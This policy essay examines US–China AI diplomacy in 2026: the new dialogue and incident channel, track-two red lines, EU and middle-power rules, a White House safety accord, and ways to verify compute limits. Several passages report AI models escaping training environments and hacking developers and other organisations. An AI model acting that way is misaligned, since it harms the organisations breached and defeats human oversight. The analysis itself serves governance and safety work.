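The official talks did not continue when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October and agreed on a trade truce but did not start talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks planned for autumn 2026 as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

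The next official session took place in September 2026, twenty-eight months after the Geneva meeting. At the pace estimated by the UN's scientific panel, AI agents' ability to complete software tasks grew at least sixteenfold in that time.

The restart began with Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, answering a question at a briefing, said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. He gave no date or agenda. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists discussed the "uncertain promise" of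 the new channels.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Chinese officials who believe this have a reason to wait for a better offer.

### Xi's visit to Washington, September 2026

By September, AI was at the top of the agenda for the next meeting because of worries about catastrophic risk, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Incidents over the summer had given both governments some cause for alarm. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic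 found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Models from Google and from the Chinese company Moonshot also acted outside the limits of their safety tests.

The American side wanted to discuss the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property, including the complaints about distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Curi and Caputo (2026) that Washington was ready to talk about risks the two countries share (*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

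Bessent met Chinese officials led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September, four days before the presidents' talks. Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The negotiators did not discuss chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). This removed the most obvious cause of a deadlock like the one in Geneva, but left unaddressed the measure that China resents most. Bessent called the day "very successful" in CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese side called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

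Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, on his first state visit there since 2015. According to the Chinese account of his talks with Trump, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The White House published its list of results late on Friday night, and China published its own the next day.

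*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes accounts from the White House and the Chinese State Council, which agree on the substance. The governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. Both accounts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that both governments count the Manhattan session as the first. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese State Council promised it "in" November.

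The two governments differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and called the new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The State Council called it the China–US AI Dialogue and wrote of "AI incidents". Both names cover the same systems, so the difference is harmless in itself. But if China never agreed to the term, the White House listed an agreement that did not exist, and if China did agree, it ignored the agreement within a day. Either would be a poor start, because the two governments will have to agree on what counts as an incident.

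Neither government named a leader for the dialogue when announcing it. Bessent has done most of the public work on the American side, and He Lifeng was his counterpart in Manhattan. Both men also run the trade negotiations, which gives the AI talks more direct access to both presidents than the diplomats who went to Geneva in 2024 had. This overlap also means that the people discussing dangerous models are mainly specialists in tariffs and finance, and that either government could trade a concession on AI for one on soybeans.

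### What has happened since

China's government described the dialogue as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But within days of Xi's departure, Trump ruled out combining American and Chinese work on AI, although the two countries could exchange warnings without sharing any technology.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, the day AI100 published its report. He told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the dialogue should protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings between them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the subjects are to include how to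 assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge. This agenda is more ambitious than the September announcements, which mention neither subject.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the next exchange was still to come as of 17 November. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the exchange took place. They may have met without announcing it, or they may regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as a substitute.

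Trump and Xi had that conversation on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting was their third of the year and lasted about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xi nevertheless called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have guardrails, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. He also told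 the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible if he wants guardrails that the two presidents arrange between themselves.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China confirmed this, it would be the most important result of the year and go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But in the same interview Bessent limited the point to "major" military actions, which might exclude a drone choosing a single target. Xinhua reports only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, and does not mention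 a military agreement. Both governments published the Lima commitment, whereas this one comes from one American official's television interview. In the same week, however, American diplomats in Geneva were arguing for optional guidelines on autonomous weapons.

### What an incident channel could do

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The case for such a channel is clearest in an accident like the one in July. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese bank. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers but cannot tell whether a company lost control or an intelligence agency ordered it. An early call from Washington could explain what happened, tell the bank how to recognise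 the agents, and make retaliation less likely.

That call can help only if the company notices the escape and quickly tells its own government. Officials must then decide that the incident is serious enough to report, knowing that they will be admitting a weakness to a rival. Somebody in Beijing must answer and believe the explanation, even though a government that had ordered the attack would give the same one. Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes.

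In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, so both knew in advance what had to be reported. AI incidents are harder to define because they range from a chatbot's bad advice to an attack on a power grid, but the United States and China could begin with a short list of incidents, such as AI agents breaking into computers in the other country.

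China's record with crisis lines is also discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to suspend contacts to show displeasure. In July 2024, for example, it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A channel for AI incidents would be most useful in the kind of crisis in which China has refused to talk.

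Even a reliable channel would not let either government verify anything, since each would report only what it chose to. In the game described earlier, the channel could make each government somewhat more confident that the other will show restraint, but it would hardly improve the chance of detecting cheating.

### Unofficial channels

Scientists, companies and research institutes from the two countries kept meeting when officials did not, in what diplomats call "track two" talks. Participants can explore ideas without committing their governments, and some of them advise those governments.

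The best-known series of talks among scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai produced further statements.

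The red lines are more specific than anything the two governments have agreed on. Two months later, the Seoul ministers' statement also mentioned self-copying, though the idea was already common among safety researchers. No government has turned the list into rules. The dialogues show that leading Chinese and Western scientists can agree on what would be intolerable, so scientific disagreement on that question does not explain the deadlock between officials.

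The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The participants' work includes a shared glossary of AI terms, because officials negotiating over "autonomous" systems or human "control" need to know that the English and Chinese words mean the same thing. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion Brookings hosted on how to make the new official dialogue work.

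The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had sent people to two confidential meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva the previous year. The participants discussed AI risks and safety research but published no agreement. Such meetings have probably become harder to arrange since American developers began accusing Chinese ones of copying their models.

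### Measured against the four tests

The two governments have produced very little shared text: the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons and two matching announcements from September 2026, which they published separately. Only the Lima sentence is specific enough to say what would count as breaking it.

The dialogue is the best candidate for a standing institution. It has a name, a broad subject and a promised second session, but no published agenda, staff or permanent schedule. If the November exchange took place, the dialogue is closer to being a standing institution than it was in September. Otherwise, it has already missed the first date set for it.

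None of the talks created legal duties. There is no public sign that the talks led either government to delay a model, limit a weapon or share a warning. The incident channel would change the governments' conduct the first time someone used it for a real incident.

The panel's claim is thus nearly right if it refers to legal duties and conduct, but wrong if it refers to institutions. Neither the twelve takeaways nor Kommersant's account of the report mentions the September agreement, so it is unclear whether the panel took the agreement into account. The main writing workshop was in early 2026, before the presidents met in Beijing, but the panel went on revising for many rounds.

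### A real opening or too thin to matter

Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund argues for keeping expectations of the talks low but not abandoning them. He says the two countries have different priorities, politics and business models, and that earlier engagement brought mostly frustration. But he thinks they can begin to build the channels they will need once the risks are harder to ignore. The summer's incidents support his argument, because developers in both countries lost control of models, so neither government can treat escapes as the other's problem.

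The presidents' attention also helps the dialogue. They have met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The AI talks survived the new chip restrictions of 16 November, at least to the extent that both men spoke in favour of cooperation three days later. The two sides also have some common ground on substance. Trump's administration reviews frontier models before release under a scheme that Welch calls nominally "voluntary", so Bessent can describe an American practice when he proposes to discuss how to assess models before deployment.

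Sceptics can point out that the two sides have so far agreed mainly to talk. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the September visit as "marked more by pomp than substance", and its other results included coal purchases and two pandas for an American zoo. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, thinks farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chips and might be a better place to build trust. Bessent himself used the race framing when he told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to stay ahead.

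The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally, and it may not last if they fall out or one of them leaves office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the same officials handle trade and AI, so a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks as well. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already see the new chip restrictions as a test of the détente.

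The sceptics have the better case for now, because none of the features that would make the channel useful in an emergency has appeared in the public record. But the missing features are fairly modest. The governments could publish a list of reportable incidents, name a responsible official on each side and run a joint exercise without giving up any chips, models or weapons. If they have not done even that after several more meetings, a lack of time will no longer plausibly explain the delay.

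## Whether rules can work without both countries

Official talks between Washington and Beijing are producing little, so it matters whether others can make useful rules without the two countries. According to Kommersant, the panel thinks they can't. The evidence supports the panel's view for some risks but not others, and even an agreement between the two countries would leave gaps.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

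Almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. It reports that by 30 July 2026, no developer based in any of them had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold in a Californian law. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train smaller general-purpose models.

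Most of the figures below come from the AI Index, as presented in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) and AI-Radar's *The Global AI Landscape*. The last row is the UN scientific panel's estimate.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Arena score of the best model, early 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
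| Share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | About 75% | About 15% |

Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Stanford HAI puts the American lead at 2.7 per cent, but the scores work like chess ratings, so the gap in points is more informative. A gap of 39 points means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

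The investment figures probably exaggerate the American lead, because they leave out Chinese state money. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House, cites a forecast of $98 billion for China's AI investment in 2025, nearly eight times the figure for private investment. The United States also leads in data centres, with 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to the news site MeriTalk, although that total counts a small server hall the same as a giant AI site.

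A rule on frontier training would miss most of the world's computing power if it left out the United States. Leaving out China would miss much less, but the Chinese models left uncovered would be almost as good as the American ones. Chip production depends on more countries. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

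### Why leaving one country out invites the other to refuse

If the United States capped the size of training runs and China did not, American developers could lose customers and engineers to Chinese rivals, and the US military might lose an advantage. Americans would also still be exposed to any danger from the largest models, since Chinese developers could build them. If only China had a cap, Chinese companies could complain to Beijing about the same disadvantages. Similarly, in the worked game described earlier, restraint is the better choice for a government only if it expects the other to show restraint too.

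The United States has objected before to treaties that did not bind China. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that did not also commit developing countries, including China, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. When Trump left the 1987 treaty with Moscow on medium-range missiles in 2019, his government's main complaint was Russian cheating, but he also objected that China remained free to build such missiles.

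A rule covering both countries would still face obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that it currently prefers not to regulate them at all. They say China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

All this applies to rules that burden a country more than they benefit it. Other rules mostly benefit the people who live under them, so a government has a reason to adopt them on its own. Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. California's 2025 law imposes duties on developers of frontier models concerning catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents. China and California both acted without waiting for an international agreement. So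 the panel's claim is wrong if "rules" means any rules, but much more plausible if it means burdensome limits on frontier development.

### The EU's reach abroad

The EU can regulate American and Chinese developers without their governments' consent, because those developers want to sell in Europe. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risks. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

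Supporters hope for a "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow European rules everywhere because making a second version of a product would cost too much. Many companies did this after the EU tightened data protection in 2018, since they had to rebuild the systems that stored people's data and saw no point in keeping weaker ones elsewhere.

Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI will follow the same pattern. Sceptics say a developer can sell one model everywhere and give only Europeans the full risk assessments and disclosures, because a second set of documents adds little to the cost of building the model. Others answer that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost too much.

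Both sides may be right about different duties. If a developer removes dangerous biology papers from the training data to satisfy Europe, users in Brazil get the safer model too, but they gain little if it writes a longer report for the Commission. Wilkinson and colleagues find that the Brussels Effect has not yet appeared in AI, and that many countries which might have copied the EU have turned elsewhere. They also compare the €1 billion the EU set aside to implement and enforce the act with the $527 billion analysts expected the largest data-centre companies to invest in 2026.

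Even with a larger budget, the act would not cover AI used only for military or national security purposes, and a developer could still avoid it by not offering a model in Europe. So although the EU can make commercial AI safer well beyond its borders, it cannot stop a dangerous project in Nevada or Inner Mongolia if the owners do not plan to sell in Europe.

### Middle powers acting together

Other middle powers have been active on AI policy, but few of their rules bind frontier model developers. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance and strategies of their twenty jurisdictions for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU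 legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

The prohibitions concern how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so a regulator usually has to wait until someone has misused a model. Almost all the public bodies that evaluate models also lack the power to act on their findings.

Anton Leicht, an analyst whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that it has become counterproductive for middle powers to use domestic law to constrain frontier developers, and that they should govern how people deploy AI instead. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that middle powers can close many gaps in their own laws before any international agreement on which abilities to prohibit, and can build much of the machinery that a later treaty would need. Kenya and Nigeria, for instance, are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for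 providers.

Middle powers could gain more influence by acting as a group. If twenty governments demanded the same test before buying a model, a developer would have a stronger reason to run it than if only one did. The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines could go further and sell only to data centres that accept inspection. But so far they have restricted exports mainly to China and under American pressure. They would run a much greater risk by using the same leverage against the United States, which many of them depend on for defence.

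*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines an alliance that includes Washington, in the form of an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Having all the main AI countries in one forum would have advantages, but according to the paper, an agency of the United States and its allies without China is more likely, and chip export controls could encourage countries to join. Such a group would cover most of the world's AI computing power. But Beijing already describes the chip controls as containment, and would probably say the same of an agency built on them.

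### National rules and the White House Accord

American developers have also made promises without any treaty. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and describes four layers of control:

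1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both during training and in use. This includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
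4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

Officials from Trump's AI task force later met the companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and have dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

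The outside auditor improves on the promises companies made in Seoul, which left each developer to judge its own work. But the developers will choose and pay the auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client, as accountants sometimes do. None of the four layers requires a company to withhold a model. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories acknowledge that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

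The accord is still evidence against a broad version of the panel's claim. The companies that signed it build most American frontier models, and they didn't wait for China. It is weaker evidence that more demanding rules can work the same way, because Trump wants the companies to press ahead and has kept the promises undemanding enough for them to do so.

### The crisis argument

Wilkinson and colleagues think a disaster may bring about the cooperation that diplomacy has not. In their view, better-designed summits cannot overcome the deadlock, because the main players' interests conflict. Those interests would change for a while after a serious crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI, a deadly mistake by an autonomous weapon, or a system escaping human control. Leaders would have to decide quickly, opponents would find it harder to block action, and inaction would look worse than cooperation.

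Their main precedents come from other fields. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international standards for banks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led governments to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies. The COVID-19 pandemic is the cautionary case, because governments responded separately and often in conflicting ways. The researchers conclude that crises produce better rules when institutions, experts and monitoring systems already exist. They recommend that governments draft treaties in advance, give safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and prepare ways to shut down a dangerous model.

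Chernobyl, which they also cite, shows that governments can agree quickly on some rules and slowly on others. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted conventions on notifying and helping each other after a nuclear accident. Agreeing on the safety of the reactors themselves was much harder than promising a warning because it meant changing an industry, and governments did not adopt a convention on it until 1994.

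Events in 2026 followed a similar pattern. In May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The change came after Anthropic's Mythos and similar models proved able to find security flaws in software extremely quickly. The accord and the US–China dialogue then followed the summer's escapes from test environments. So alarm has led even a government opposed to regulation to act, but so far only through voluntary promises and talks.

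A larger shock might do more. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations survey of over 350 experts, found that more than 70 per cent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. An accident could also make it less coherent if each country blamed the other, or if a frightened government took over its leading laboratory and worked in secret.

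The crisis argument doesn't really contradict the panel. A disaster that brought Washington and Beijing to an agreement would secure their cooperation, so it would not show that rules can work without it. Waiting for a disaster is also a poor plan for dealing with loss of control, since the first serious accident might be too large to recover from.

### Which risks a partial agreement can reduce

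Whether both countries are needed depends largely on who suffers when someone stays outside the rule.

| Risk | What a partial agreement can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer harm, such as false medical advice | Let regulators fine the seller or ban the product in their own market | Small foreign services that regulators cannot reach |
| Harm to children | Require age limits and safer design in the products children use | Abusive images made with models anyone can download |
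| AI-aided weapons | Make the covered models less helpful to attackers | Attackers can switch to another capable model |
| Loss of control over AI | Make an accident at a covered developer less likely | An accident elsewhere could harm everyone |

A country that protects its own consumers gets most of the benefit even if no other country does the same. Much the same is true of child safety in apps and chatbots, but less so for generated images. As Schwab and colleagues point out, a developer's choices about training data and safety training determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, and offenders can use the model wherever it is available.

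With weapons, the least protected capable model matters most. If nine developers refuse to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious but a tenth developer's model gives the full answer, a determined attacker needs only the tenth. The nine refusals still help against attackers who are careless or would not find the tenth model, but they remove much less than nine-tenths of the risk. Governments can also act outside AI, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

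Partial rules can reduce the risk of loss of control more than the panel's claim implies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developers in each of two countries have a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If one country eliminates its risk, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. That is a large gain, but few people would consider the remaining risk acceptable. The gain also disappears if the other country sees an opportunity to lead and takes more chances. If its yearly risk doubles to 4 per cent, it alone has about a 34 per cent chance of causing a disaster over the decade.

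### What a two-country rule would need

An agreement to restrict frontier AI would need a limit that both sides can measure, a way to check compliance, and a response to breaches. Computing power is the obvious thing to measure, since California and the EU already use it. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would keep about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips busy for 100 days, assuming each runs at 40 per cent of its maximum speed. A data centre with that many chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The same training would need fewer chips if they were newer.

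The measure would need regular revision. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a developer could reach the same ability with a tenth of the operations after a little over three years. The two countries might also disagree on what to measure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a committee of the China-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by its abilities and sets no fixed threshold for computing power. Abilities are closer to what people fear, but inspectors can count chips more easily than they can agree on whether a model is dangerous.

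Proposals for checking such a limit combine several methods, most of which nobody yet uses for international checks on AI.

| Method | What it would show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by developers | Large training runs, test results and incidents | Exist in some laws and voluntary schemes, but not between the two countries |
| Satellite images and estimates of power use | The location and rough size of large data centres | Available now, but no AI agreement relies on them |
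| Joint monitoring of gates and fences | Chips entering or leaving a data centre | Used at missile plants under US–Soviet treaties; a proposal for AI |
| Cameras inside data centres | Whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips | Standard for companies' own security; access for foreign inspectors is a proposal |
| Measurements of power, heat and network traffic | Whether chips are training a large model | A proposal |
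| Identifiers and limits built into chips | Which chips are where, and how they work together | A proposal that needs further engineering |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of gates and fences as highly feasible, with under two years of preparation. Inferring chip use from electricity use is harder if a data centre mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with other kinds.

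The most intrusive proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Countries would accept continuous on-site checks of how much their declared data centres use their chips. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm this. The treaty would also support restrictions on how fast chips exchange data. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, but many ordinary uses of a finished model do not.

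These methods might ease China's objection to verification, because counting chips and measuring electricity use do not require access to a model's weights. Chinese experts have shown some interest in verification in general. The World Internet Conference committee, whose contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, wants countries to coordinate verification so that others can check safety commitments. But its report excludes military AI and does not represent the Chinese government's position.

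The Cold War suggests that verification could start with what each side can see from outside. Moscow long refused on-site inspections, so the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence. Foreign inspectors came later. But a data centre training a dangerous model looks much the same from outside as one running a film recommendation system.

Undeclared sites would be another weakness. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq accepted IAEA inspections of its declared nuclear sites while pursuing a secret weapons programme. A country could likewise show inspectors its declared data centres and train models elsewhere with smuggled chips or chips of its own design. An agreement would therefore need to track chips from the factory onwards and give inspectors the right to enter suspicious buildings.

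Breaches would require a fast response. If a forbidden training run takes 100 days and inspectors need six months to prove it, the country that cheated will have the finished model before anyone acts. The other country could resume its own large training runs, cut off chips or impose tariffs. No court could force either country back into compliance, and each could veto action in the UN Security Council. The threat to resume racing may deter cheating, but carrying it out would end the agreement.

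### Developers elsewhere and downloadable models

Even perfect compliance by the two countries would not cover developers elsewhere. For the largest training runs, this gap is fairly small at present because other developers are well behind in scale, but it may grow. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 54 per cent of experts expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to develop frontier models by 2035, while 46 per cent expected only two or three actors to be able to do so. Given this disagreement, a negotiator would be unwise to assume that today's concentration will last.

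The United States and China could slow the spread of advanced AI by controlling exports of chips and access to data centres. Other countries would probably want something in return, such as cheap access to the best models. If they got nothing, many governments would see a US–China rule as an agreement between the two countries to keep the technology for themselves.

Open-weight models are harder to contain. An agreement could stop developers in the two countries from publishing new models above a certain level of danger, but it would come too late for those already published, which users can improve with further training. The agreement would therefore help most with risks that only the largest future models pose. It would do less about fraud, cyberattacks or weapons once published models are good enough to help with them.

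### Two arms-control precedents

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that two rivals can set rules for the world. The United States and the Soviet Union presented matching drafts in 1967, during their arms race, and the treaty entered into force in 1970. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The others promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections in exchange for help with civilian nuclear energy and a commitment from the five to negotiate on disarmament. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

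This suggests that Washington and Beijing may find it easier to agree on limits for others' AI than for their own. For example, both have reason to keep weapons-capable models away from terrorists. But the nuclear treaty did not end the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose combined arsenals kept growing until 1986. Much of the danger from frontier AI comes from what the United States and China are building, so a similar treaty would not cover the most important systems.

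The technology is also less suited to such a bargain. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes specialised plants, and a country cannot copy the finished material, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in minutes. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical, expensive and hard to make, but ordinary businesses need them in large numbers. Unlike warheads, the leading models are products that private companies build and expect to sell to as many customers as possible.

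By contrast, Canada and other middle powers, working with campaigners, left the Geneva talks that any large power could block and agreed on a treaty banning landmines in 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost stopped. The ban also influenced the United States, which hardly used such mines for more than two decades.

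That influence weakened when members felt threatened by a country outside the treaty. Russia laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine after invading in 2022, and the United States supplied mines to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave the treaty. A government whose main rival stayed outside an AI agreement would have the same reason to refuse restraint.

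Campaigners could try this route for autonomous weapons, which many armies may otherwise buy. A ban might discourage even countries that refused to join from using them. The route would work less well for frontier AI. Members of the landmine treaty had millions of mines to destroy, but a ban on dangerous frontier training would stop almost nothing without the United States and China, because other countries do hardly any of it.
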